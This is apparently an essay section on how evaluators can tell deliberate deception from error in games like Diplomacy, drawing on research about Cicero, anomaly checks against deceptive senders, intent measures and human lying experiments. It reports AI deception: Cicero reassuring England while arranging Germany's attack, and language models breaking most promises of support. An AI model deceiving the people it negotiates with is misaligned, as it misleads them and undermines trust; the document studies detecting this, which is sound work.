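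| Sender | Receiver | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| person | person | 21.1% |
| person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | person | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

If Ana's message had a 21.1% chance of changing Ben's move, it would be worth about 1.1 to her, not 5. An evaluator who used Cicero to predict how Ben would respond to a human sender would estimate its value at only 0.4, because Cicero followed human suggestions less than half as often as people did.

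These percentages are rough, because a player who changes his plan after a message may be responding to something another player wrote. The measure also misses messages that persuade someone to keep a plan he was about to drop. In a check on about 4,800 messages, the program that detected successful persuasion had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. Still, a record of what receivers were planning is much better evidence than a guess based on how a strong player would move.

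The receiver's real response tells us only what the message did. Intent still depends on the response that the sender expected.

### How far ahead?

CTRL-D changes the players' actions for one turn and uses Cicero's value function to estimate the rewards from the rest of the game. That estimate probably leaves out the harm from a bad reputation. A commenter on the forum post *Meta AI announces Cicero* describes the value model as "dialogue-free", and according to another post, *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, copies of Cicero didn't exchange messages while they trained against each other. If the function depends only on the board, it gives a position the same value whether Ana reached it by breaking a promise or by an attack she never promised not to make, even though Ben would feel differently about the two.

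Suppose that after each turn there is a probability d that Ana and Ben will face each other again. Ben withdraws every turn until Ana attacks him, then stays on guard permanently, a rule game theorists call a *grim trigger*. Tempted Ana gets 6 a turn for as long as she keeps her word, or 6/(1 − d) in total. If she attacks now, she gets 8 this turn and 3 in every later one, or 8 + 3d/(1 − d). Keeping her word is better if d is above 0.4. At d = 0.6, for example, keeping it is worth 15 and attacking is worth 12.5. An evaluator who looks only at the present turn will therefore find that she gains 2 by breaking her word, even though keeping it may be worth more to her over all the turns.

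There is some evidence that people consider retaliation. In the 2024 games, people marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all people's messages. But people wrote to Cicero more often, so a fairer comparison divides by the number of messages to each kind of receiver, which gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the difference to players' belief that Cicero would not hold grudges.

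That explanation is plausible, but people may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine, and players had to guess which of their opponents were machines. The rates of broken commitments differ slightly in the other direction. The researchers' program flagged them in 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other, though only about half of those it flagged were real.

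Looking further ahead doesn't always favour the sender. A swindler may keep several small promises so that the victim will trust a large one. Each small promise looks honest, and even generous, if we compare outcomes one turn at a time.

### When the evaluator's values are wrong

Even an evaluator who has the right alternatives can only estimate their values. Suppose two values truly differ by 1, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the estimated difference has the wrong sign about 24% of the time.

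Reliable Ana's values for keeping and breaking her word differ by 1, so with errors of this size the evaluator will wrongly conclude about 24% of the time that she would gain from attacking. Tempted Ana's values differ by 2, so the evaluator will miss her motive less often, about 8% of the time.

Errors that affect both values equally cancel out when we subtract. For instance, an evaluator that is too optimistic about Ana's position on the whole board will overestimate the value of both withdrawing and attacking. If the errors in the two values have a correlation of 0.8, the sign of the difference is wrong only about 6% of the time. Comparing two similar positions is therefore safer than comparing two very different ones.

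An error can also make the three measures agree misleadingly, because bait and switch both start from what the receiver gets if both sides keep the deal. If the evaluator thinks this is worth 8 to Ben when it is really worth 6, bait rises from 2 to 4 and switch from 5 to 7. One mistaken estimate then makes the offer look both more tempting and more dangerous than it is.

Searching for the best or worst alternative introduces a further bias, because an option is more likely to be picked if the error in its estimate makes it look more extreme. Suppose an evaluator looks for the most damaging betrayal among ten alternatives that would all hurt the receiver equally, and the estimates of harm have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the worst-looking alternative will seem more harmful than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error. With a hundred alternatives, the exaggeration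 grows to about 2.5. A search for the best option overestimates its value in the same way.

Estimates are likely to be worst for actions that players rarely or never take. A program learns what an action is worth from games in which somebody tried it or something similar. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 games has a standard error of 0.01, but the average of four games has a standard error of 0.5. For an action that nobody has tried, the program has to extrapolate from other positions. During training, a program that overrates an action will try it and get worse results than it predicted, which corrects the estimate. If it underrates an action, it may never try it, so the estimate may never be corrected.

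Estimating values is a particular problem when judging intent, because the evaluator needs values for actions that nobody took. Edge, for example, depends on what happens when the receiver accepts a request that is bad for him and the sender then exploits it. A program that plays well seldom accepts such a request, so it has little chance to learn what happens next.

Training on human games can help. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), which Wongkamjan and colleagues cite for Cicero's value function, covers Diplomacy without messages. It reports that self-play alone is not enough for the best results when a program has to cooperate with people. Its program searches for high-reward moves while staying close to a policy learned by imitating human players. An evaluator who relied on self-play alone might give almost no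 weight to moves that people often make.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games in the 2024 study, but its advantage over human players varied by country. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. As Italy, it averaged 4.1, compared with 3.9 for people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that Italy is harder for Cicero because its player has to coordinate armies and fleets. The averages for single countries are uncertain because there were so few games, but they are a reason to trust Cicero's judgement more for some countries than for others.

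Cicero can also win while badly misjudging the value of moves it would never play, because it only has to recognise its best moves.

Cicero's value estimates may also understate the benefits of talking. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues allowed three of the copies to send messages. Some groups could send only messages about moves, and others sent random messages from old games. Sending real messages about moves gained them about 0.2 supply centres more than sending random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8. If Cicero gains so little from talking, its value estimates may be a poor guide to how much an ally's trust is worth to a person.

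### An alarm for behaviour that fits no model

So far the evaluator has compared outcomes using a model of the sender. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study a receiver whose model is too simple for the sender he is facing. He can't work out what she is doing, but he can notice that her actions don't match those of any sender he can model.

The test is a repeated game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from nothing to all of it in steps of a tenth. If he accepts, they split it that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender is one of two kinds. One makes offers at random, so he should accept whatever she offers. The other wants to keep as much as she can, so he should refuse low offers until she raises them.

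A more sophisticated sender can predict how the receiver will reason. She opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces him that she is making offers at random, and then makes low offers that he accepts. Checking how likely her offers are never exposes the deception, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. She keeps between 40% and 70% more than he expects, depending on how much she insists on keeping.

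To protect the receiver, Alon and colleagues add two checks, both based on simulations of what each kind of sender he knows would do. The first compares the actual sender's pattern of offers with the simulated patterns. For offers that depend on earlier rounds, it does this by compressing her sequence with gzip, a file-compression program. A sequence that repeats too much compresses more than a typical random one. The second check compares the receiver's total reward with the totals from the simulations.

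A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so over 12 rounds the receiver can expect a total of 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If a deceiver offers 0.6 once and then 0.1 eleven times, the receiver gets only 1.7, nearly four standard deviations below the expected total. A random sender is as likely to produce this exact sequence as any other, but the reward check works because very few random sequences have such a low total.

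If the receiver finds that a sender fails either check for one of the kinds he knows, he permanently rules out that kind. Once he has ruled out all of them, he refuses every later offer (a grim trigger strategy), so both players get nothing for the rest of the game. The sophisticated sender knows about the checks, so she makes higher and more varied offers to pass them.

The results come only from simulations, but in one setting the checks cut the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. Against a sender who was willing to keep relatively little, some settings doubled the receiver's average reward from the 0.1 per round he would get as a dupe. Against a greedier sender, most settings triggered the alarm so quickly that the receiver got less than 0.1, although the sender also lost a lot.

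The receiver also wrongly ruled out senders who really were random, in just under half of the games with the loosest settings tested and in almost all of them with the strictest. The reward check is part of the reason. One of its settings requires the receiver's total to fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. By construction, a random sender fails this about 60% of the time in any one round, and she has to pass in all twelve.

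Suppose that one sender in ten is a deceiver, and that the alarm goes off for every deceiver and for half of the innocent senders. Then fewer than one in five of the senders who set it off are deceivers.

A lower rate of false alarms would improve those odds, but an anomaly would still not be evidence of intent by itself, because it shows only that the receiver's models don't predict what the sender did. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their receiver can't reason about a deceiver's intentions. They list possible innocent causes of an alarm, including a mistake by the sender, unusually erratic play and wrong assumptions about what senders want. Their reward check also reacts when the receiver gets more than he expected. A deceiver who imitates an ordinary sender closely enough will pass both checks.

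If Ana surprises Ben, he has good reason to be careful, but he can't yet conclude that she meant to mislead him. He needs to add new kinds of sender to his model, some deceitful and some not, and work out which would have behaved as she did.

### Reporting a range of verdicts

Evaluators can't remove all these sources of error, but they can check whether a verdict depends on them. The simplest check is to calculate the receiver's loss under different actions by the sender: the most profitable betrayal, a sample of likely actions, and the most damaging action. If an offer looks dangerous only in the last case, the danger may come from an action the sender would never take. Evaluators can also resample the receiver's plan, or use the plan the receiver wrote down before the negotiation.

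Using several value functions helps if they make different mistakes. In the example where the sign was wrong 24% of the time, averaging four independent estimates of each value would reduce this to about 8%. Four programs that learned from the same games probably share many mistakes, so it would be better to train some on human games and others through self-play. An evaluator who searches for the worst betrayal can choose it with one value function and estimate the damage with another. If their errors are independent, choosing the worst-looking option will not exaggerate the second estimate.

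The evaluator can then report how the answer varies. The table shows how much Tempted Ana gains in total by attacking now instead of keeping her word for as long as the game lasts. As before, Ben trusts her until she attacks and then stays on guard. We have taken the value of keeping the deal to be 6, and the rows allow for an error of 1.

| Value to Ana of each turn in which both withdraw | No further turns | 30% chance of another turn | 60% chance of another turn |
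|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −5.0 |

She gains by attacking in five of the nine cells, but the cells aren't equally plausible, so the chance that she had a motive isn't necessarily five in nine. The evaluator needs to know where the sign changes. She has a motive to break her word in every row if the game is about to end, and in no row if there is a 60% chance of another turn. At 30%, it depends on how much she values peace, and an evaluator who can't estimate that to within 1 should leave the question open.

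## Telling deceit from error when the sender plays imperfectly

Even an evaluator who knows what each outcome is worth to Ana can misjudge her, because she may not choose the action that is best for her. Suppose Ben withdraws and Ana attacks. If she is Tempted Ana, she was already planning the attack when she wrote to him. But Reliable Ana might also attack by mistake, for instance by writing down the wrong order. Or she might write in good faith and then hear a rumour that Ben will stay on guard, in which case she would rather attack and get 3 than withdraw and get 2. Ben receives the same message and suffers the same attack in all three cases, but only Tempted Ana deceived him.

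### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching the agent

The definition of intent that we applied to Ana earlier requires her utilities and beliefs, which an evaluator can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, *behavioural intention*, which replaces them with an experiment. They treat the agent as a *policy oracle*, a rule Γ that gives the policy she would follow in each version of the world. Let π be her policy in the world as it is. She behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would change her policy:

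Γ(the world as it is) ≠ Γ(the world with Y as it would be under π in the settings W).

As before, Y is a set of variables that includes the one in question, W lists the settings in which we fix them, and neither may contain anything unnecessary. The formula doesn't mention utility, so an evaluator can apply it without knowing what the agent wants. This let Ward and colleagues try it on GPT-4 and on a program that plays the video game CoinRun.

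The two definitions provably agree if the agent meets two conditions. She must be *robustly optimal*, which means she follows the best policy in the actual world and in every altered version of it. She must also choose a policy over an alternative only if it is strictly better, so if guaranteeing an outcome makes the alternative equally good, she has to switch to the alternative.

To see why the conditions matter, suppose she switches to policy π̂ when we guarantee the outcome. Fixing the outcome as it would be under π can't change what π is worth to her. If she hadn't intended to cause it by the first definition, π would still be worth more than π̂, and an optimal agent wouldn't have switched. Now suppose she did intend the outcome. Then π̂ is at least as good as π once the outcome is guaranteed. If π̂ is better, an optimal agent switches. If the two are equal, an optimal agent could choose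 either, so the proof needs the second condition.

Ana's case shows what goes wrong without that condition. When writing lowers her payoff by 0.1 and Ben is certain to withdraw, she does better by staying silent. If writing didn't lower her payoff, both options would be worth the same, and an Ana who likes to be polite might write anyway. An observer would see no change and conclude that she never meant to influence Ben. Arbitrary tie-breaking can also cause the opposite error. Suppose Ana has two equally good ways to word her message and happens to switch when we repaint the map. The behavioural definition would then wrongly imply that she intended the map's colour.

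The first condition is much harder to meet. A robustly optimal Ana would notice any change we made, work out its consequences and respond perfectly. A real player may not hear that Ben's withdrawal is now certain, or may have stopped thinking about the message. The agent also has to understand the world as the evaluator does. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. If the uncle's death had been certain anyway, Louis would have stayed at home. An evaluator who knows the pedestrian was the uncle might wrongly conclude that Louis ran him over on purpose.

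Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for example, intends to warm the room by this definition, because it turns off the heating once the room is warm. They say the definition suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent.

### One broken promise

Models of an imperfect player usually make better actions more likely but not certain. Under the *noisy-choice* rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which describes a program that infers people's goals from accounts of what they did, calls β a rationality parameter. When β is 0, the player chooses at random, and as β grows, she chooses the best action more reliably. With two actions, the probability of choosing the one worth d more is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)).

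Suppose Ana expects Ben to withdraw, and he does. Tempted Ana gets 2 more from attacking than from withdrawing, and Reliable Ana gets 1 less. At β = 1, Tempted Ana attacks with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, and Reliable Ana with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27%.

Suppose also that Ben thought Ana was only 5% likely to be the tempted type. After she attacks, the probability rises to

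(0.05 × 0.881) / (0.05 × 0.881 + 0.95 × 0.269) = 0.147.

The table repeats this for a very erratic player and a careful one. The last column gives the probability that Ana would keep her next promise if the same situation came up again.

| β | Tempted Ana attacks | Reliable Ana attacks | Probability that she is tempted, after one attack | Probability that she keeps her next promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
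| 0.2 | 60% | 45% | 7% | 54% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 15% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 5% | 53% | 45% |

At β = 0.2, Ben learns almost nothing from the broken promise, because Reliable Ana attacks by mistake nearly half the time. At β = 3 she hardly ever does, so the attack is much stronger evidence. Even then, the evaluator can be only 53% sure that Ana is the tempted type, because reliable players were 19 times as common to begin with.

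Ben's next decision also depends on β. He should withdraw if Ana is more than 50% likely to keep her word. After one broken promise, he should stay on guard if he knows she is a careful player, but still accept her next offer if she is erratic, although at β = 0.2 her chance of keeping her word is only just above 50%.

An evaluator can estimate β from moves unrelated to promises. A player who passes up an extra 1 unit of value about 5% of the time has a β near 3, and one who does so about 27% of the time has a β near 1. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so an evaluator can't apply a β estimated on one scale of values to another. In Austria's offer to Italy, Cicero's estimates differed by about 0.1 at most. With differences that small, a player with a β of 1 would choose the better move only about 52% of the time.

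Noise also weakens the behavioural test. At β = 1, either Ana writes to Ben more than 99% of the time when she needs to persuade him. If he is certain to withdraw anyway, silence is better by only 0.1, so she still writes about 48% of the time. An evaluator who ran the experiment once would therefore miss her intent nearly half the time. Even at β = 3, she writes about 43% of the time when he is certain to withdraw. The evaluator has to repeat the experiment and compare how often she writes in each case.

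### How close an agent came to causing an outcome

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) measures intent on a scale, so an agent can count as trying even if it acts imperfectly. The method is for use after an accident, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. It requires the agent's policy and a model that gives the probability of every possible next step.

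For each moment before the accident, they calculate the probability of a collision under three policies: the one most likely to cause it (P_max), the one least likely to (P_min), and the agent's own (P). The *scope of agency* is how much the agent's choices could matter:

σ = P_max − P_min.

The *intention quotient* is how far the agent went towards the most dangerous policy:

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

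Suppose the chance of a collision is 77% under the safest driving, 95% under the most dangerous and 90% under the car's own policy. Then the scope of agency is 0.18 and the intention quotient is about 0.72. The car drove almost as dangerously as it could, but even the safest driving would probably have led to a collision.

To judge a sequence of moments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope σ and separately average the quotient ρ, weighting each moment by its σ. Moments when the car could do little therefore have little effect on the average of ρ. For example, if one moment has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.1, and another has a quotient of 0.2 and a scope of 0.8, the weighted average quotient is 0.29.

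In the case study, a result counts as evidence of intent if the quotient ρ is at least 0.75 and as evidence against it if ρ is at most 0.25, provided the scope σ is at least 0.5. Any other result is inconclusive. The study simulates a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The comparison excludes any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because otherwise the safest policy would be never to drive. The collision has a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18, so the result is inconclusive.

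They then generate counterfactual scenarios in which the car and pedestrian follow the same paths, but the road might be less slippery, the pedestrian more cautious, or the truck gone. They add five scenarios at a time and recompute the averages until they reach a verdict or hit a limit. With 20 added scenarios, the average quotient is 0.84 and the average scope is 0.50, which they count as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. The scope rises because many of the new scenarios give the car a real chance to avoid the collision.

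They also compare this driver with two others. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* how he designed all three, so we can check the verdicts against the right answers.

| How the driver was designed | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intent |
| to ignore the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | inconclusive |
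| to be cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | no intent |

The verdicts match the designs, and the middle result is probably the most useful. Cano Córdoba suggests that recklessness and negligence produce middling quotients, because a reckless driver doesn't wait for the pedestrian to be vulnerable. But three simulated drivers in one scene only demonstrate the method and don't validate it. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and says a proper test would compare the results with people's judgements of intent.

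We can apply the same measure to Ana. Once Ben has withdrawn, she can make an attack certain or rule it out, so the scope of agency is 1 and the quotient is the probability that she attacks. At β = 3, the thresholds classify both Anas correctly. At β = 1, Tempted Ana's quotient of 0.88 counts as evidence that she meant to attack, but Reliable Ana's 0.27 is slightly too high to clear her. At β = 0.2, both quotients are inconclusive.

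But the quotient doesn't separate aims from side effects. Tempted Ana wants the border and doesn't care whether Ben suffers, but if we take Ben's loss as the outcome, her quotient is just as high. The owner who bombs his own plane for the insurance would also score close to 1 for the passengers' deaths. The measure therefore picks up oblique intent as well as direct intent. That may suit an accident investigation, but to find out what the agent wanted, an evaluator needs scenarios in which the aim and the side effect can occur separately.

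Cano Córdoba's measure also doesn't account for beliefs. He imagines a car that misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80, and so speeds up to 80 in every 30 zone. By his measure, the car shows evidence of intentional speeding there, although it is trying to obey the signs. He argues that for other road users the flaw is equivalent to deliberate speeding. This is reasonable for road safety, but it doesn't work for deception, because a sender who misreads the map and passes on the mistake in good faith hasn't deceived anyone.

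Cano Córdoba also defines an agent as *committed* to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the goal is possible and not yet almost certain. This suggests a way to tell a premeditated betrayal from a change of plan. If Ana's quotient for attacking Ben was already high when she wrote to him, she was probably planning to break her promise, but if it rose only after she heard the rumour, she probably changed her mind.

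### Players who don't think far enough ahead

The noisy-choice rule treats mistakes as random slips, but players often make mistakes because they lack the time or ability to think a plan through. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) try to infer goals from such mistakes. They note that even 18-month-old infants will help an adult whose plan has failed, which suggests that the infants can tell what the adult was trying to do.

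Their approach is a form of *inverse planning*. The observer lists possible goals, works out how someone with each goal would probably act, and favours the goals that best predict what the agent did. Their version differs in its model of the agent, which searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly chosen limit, then carries out the part it has found. When that part runs out or something unexpected happens, the agent plans again. The observer's program keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends each guess as new actions come in, and gives more weight to those that fit the actions.

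In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key to get a little closer, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. A perfect planner who wanted that gem would never have used the key there, but a short-sighted one easily might, and the program correctly infers the goal from the failed plan. They report that their method beat an older one based on noisy choice. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines the two approaches in an agent that plans with limited computation and then chooses noisily among the actions it has considered.

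When there is a 60% chance of another turn, keeping her word is worth 15 to Tempted Ana over all the turns, and attacking now is worth 12.5. At β = 1, she would attack about 8% of the time if she were far-sighted. If she considered only the present turn, she would compare 8 for attacking with 6 for keeping her word, and attack 88% of the time. So if she attacks, the evaluator should suspect that she wasn't thinking ahead, and needn't conclude that she values Ben's border unusually highly.

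This approach is useful for judging messages because it estimates what the sender was planning at each moment as well as what she wanted. When Ana wrote to Ben, she may have been planning to attack or planning to withdraw. Or she may have thought only as far as getting his army off the border, without deciding what to do next. By Marsili's account, a promise is insincere if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it, so Ana's promise was insincere even if she was undecided. But in that case she had not planned a betrayal, and an evaluator who considers only the first two possibilities will misdescribe her.

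### Behaviour that fits any goal

All these methods make assumptions about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an evaluator can't avoid this. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into a policy:

p(R) = π.

The evaluator sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. But any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces that policy whatever the reward.

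Suppose Ana makes promises and breaks them whenever doing so gains her territory. She may want territory and be good at getting it, she may want to *lose* territory and be very bad at it, or she may want nothing and act this way by reflex. All three accounts predict the same moves. The noisy-choice rule has the same problem, because reversing the signs of β and every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

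More observation can't settle this by itself, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the evaluator knows the agent's whole policy. They also show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. "She wants whatever she does" is among the simplest explanations of any policy, and "she wants the opposite and always fails" is about as simple as the sensible account. They conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify a person's particular biases and their strength. Their formal results depend on using a programming language they consider reasonable.

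People still judge each other's aims every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will let an evaluator infer the rest.

For a game player, some of these assumptions are modest. The rules of Diplomacy define winning, so we can assume most players want more supply centres, and check this against moves that involve no promises. We can also assume they make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. With these assumptions, repeated observations help a great deal.

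Suppose Ana and Ben face the same choice ten times, she expects him to withdraw every time, and we know β is 1. We initially think she is 5% likely to be the tempted type.

| Attacks in ten rounds | Probability that she is tempted |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 95% |

An evaluator who counts only broken promises will be too suspicious, because kept promises are evidence too. At β = 1, Tempted Ana keeps her word only 12% of the time and Reliable Ana 73%, so a kept promise is stronger evidence that she is reliable than a broken one is that she is tempted. After one of each, the probability that she is tempted is about 3%, lower than it was before either promise.

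These calculations fail if Ana's mistakes are systematic. Suppose Reliable Ana means every promise when she makes it, but always loses her nerve before the orders are due and convinces herself that Ben will stay on guard. At β = 1, she attacks 73% of the time. After a hundred rounds and 73 attacks, the evaluator would be almost certain that she was Tempted Ana. The evaluator becomes more confident in the wrong answer as the rounds accumulate because it never considered a nervous but honest sender.

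The evaluator can add a nervous sender to the list of possibilities, but a nervous sender who attacks 73% of the time is hard to tell from a tempted one who attacks 88% of the time. It would be easier to change the situation so that Ana could see Ben withdraw before she moved, which would leave her no reason to be nervous. Reliable Ana would then attack only 27% of the time, while Tempted Ana would still attack 88%.

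### Did Cicero plan its betrayals?

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, is a good test of these distinctions because it kept an explicit plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes how it worked. Before Cicero sent a message, its planning program chose the moves Cicero currently intended to make and moves for the recipient, and a language model wrote a message to match. It replanned as the conversations went on. By this account, Cicero's promises were honest when it sent them, and it broke them only when its plans later changed.

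Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, accuse Cicero of premeditated deception. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that England trusted it. They argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero made its arrangement with Germany before it reassured England.

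The order of the messages supports Park and colleagues. Cicero was honest only if it agreed to the attack, switched to a plan to protect England, wrote to England, and then switched back. This is still possible, because the transcript records Cicero's messages but not its plans.

Cicero's logs could settle the matter if they recorded the plan behind each message and the time of every change. If the plan behind the message to England already included helping Germany's attack, the promise was false when Cicero sent it. If that plan included defending England, and later entries show a switch, the makers' account is right about this message. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's plans from its internal logs in their 24 games, but they did so before each round of negotiation, and we would need the plan for each message.

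The logs might also show a possibility that neither side describes, which is that Cicero's plan for that turn was just to keep its fleets where they were. That plan would be consistent with both the promise to England and the agreement with Germany, because a plan is a set of moves, while "I will defend you" covers situations that may never arise. The language model might then have produced the reassurance because human players write that sort of thing, with no plan behind it. To find out whether Cicero sent the message *in order to* mislead England, we would have to rerun its program with England's trust guaranteed and see whether it still sent the message. We would have to do this many times, because a language model's wording varies by chance.

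### Broken promises among language models

Language models with no special training in Diplomacy also break many promises. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked four models in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them. The table gives the share of each kind of promise that each model broke, to the nearest percent.

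| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to support a unit | 66% | 72% | 76% | 74% |
| to join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| not to attack | 19% | 49% | 29% | 34% |
| to stay neutral | 10% | 30% | 23% | 25% |

All four models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to attack together or to support another unit. Duffy and colleagues call these figures "betrayal rates" and suggest that the models have some grasp of the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, since they tend to keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom.

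At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model has to remember a promise of support and write one particular order correctly to keep it, but it can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing. A model that forgot every promise it made would therefore break most of its promises to support a unit or join an attack, and keep many of the others. In a separate experiment with the wording of the instructions, Mistral Small initially ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time.

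The models also made technical errors, and in the main benchmark the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. If the errors were spread evenly, that rate would be too low to explain the broken promises, but Duffy and colleagues say that support orders were often invalid. The judging is also uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. All three were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right.

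These figures measure how often the models failed to do what they had said, whether because of a planned lie, a change of mind or a forgotten promise. Each model also kept a private diary of its strategy during the games, which could provide better evidence of intent. If a model had already written in its diary that it would attack when it promised support, that would be a strong sign of deceit. A model that tried to order the support it had promised but got the notation wrong broke its promise by mistake.

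## Testing human senders by changing the game

Few people record their plans during a game, and if we ask them afterwards why they sent a message, they may not tell us. But an experimenter can put the same person in a second situation that lacks one possible reason for the message, much as Compagno proposed for athletes, and see whether the behaviour changes. Economists have tried this on people who can mislead a stranger for money. The experimenter can observe what a sender does in other circumstances instead of calculating it, but has to be sure that the second situation removes only the reason in question.

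### Two options and two messages

The experiments use a game that the economist Gneezy introduced in *Deception* (2005). Only the sender knows what each of the two options, A and B, pays. She sends the receiver either the message "Option A will earn you more money than option B" or the same message with the letters swapped. He then picks an option, knowing only what she has told him about the payoffs. Option A is always better for him and option B is always better for her, so the first message is true and the second is a lie.

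*Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013), which has the same main title as Gneezy's earlier paper, summarises Gneezy's results for three sets of payoffs. The last column of the table comes from a control game without messages, in which the sender chose the option herself.

| Treatment | Option A pays (sender, receiver) | Option B pays (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | Senders who chose B in the control game |
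|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| 2 | $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 91% |

Receivers followed the message about 80% of the time, so Gneezy gave the sender's choice in the control game an 80% chance of taking effect. With the odds matched, many more people chose option B than lied to get it. Gneezy concluded that people are averse to lying and also have some concern for others.

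Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, show that the same data fit a simple rule in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. If so, the number of liars should be a constant fraction of the number who want option B. Dividing the rates in the table gives 55%, 40% and 57%, and Hurkens and Kartik report that they cannot reject the rule using either Gneezy's data or their own new experiments.

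Battigalli and colleagues offer guilt as another explanation. On their account, a sender feels guilty if she thinks the receiver will get less than he expected, and she lies only if her sensitivity to guilt is below

(what she gains from option B) ÷ (the extra disappointment she expects it to cause).

Suppose that getting $5 instead of $6 disappoints the receiver by 1 unit, and getting $5 instead of $15 disappoints him by 4. The thresholds for the three treatments are then 1, 0.25 and 2.5, and they rank in the same order as the rates of lying. Battigalli and colleagues accept that a dislike of lying probably matters too, and use both it and guilt to explain the gap between the two games.

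These comparisons measure rates in groups and don't show what any particular sender was trying to do. They also count everyone who sent the true message as honest.

### Telling the truth in the hope of being disbelieved

A sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what she says can get option B by telling the truth. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) ran Gneezy's game in Germany to find out how often this happens, with 285 pairs of people and the same amounts in euros. After each sender chose a message, he asked her which option she expected the receiver to pick and how many receivers out of 100 she thought would follow a sender's message.

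Between 25% and 32% of senders, depending on the treatment, told the truth but expected the receiver to pick option B. Sutter calls these senders *sophisticated truth-tellers*. When option B would bring the sender €10 more, only 21% of those who told the truth expected the receiver to believe them. In that treatment, 59% of senders lied, but 89% expected to end up with option B.

Expecting to mislead someone isn't the same as trying to, and Sutter considers three innocent explanations. A sender might tell the truth because it is right, regardless of what she expects to happen. She might want to help the receiver but fear that he will misread her. Or she might expect him to pick option B whatever she says.

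To separate these, Sutter had 68 teams of two or three people play as senders and filmed their discussions. Of the 52 teams that sent the true message, 37 expected the receivers to pick option B. In 34 of those 37, somebody argued that the truth would earn the team more because the receivers wouldn't believe it. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying. Some teams noticed that the receivers might foresee the trick and believe the message after all, and that this reasoning could go on forever, but they all still sent the true message.

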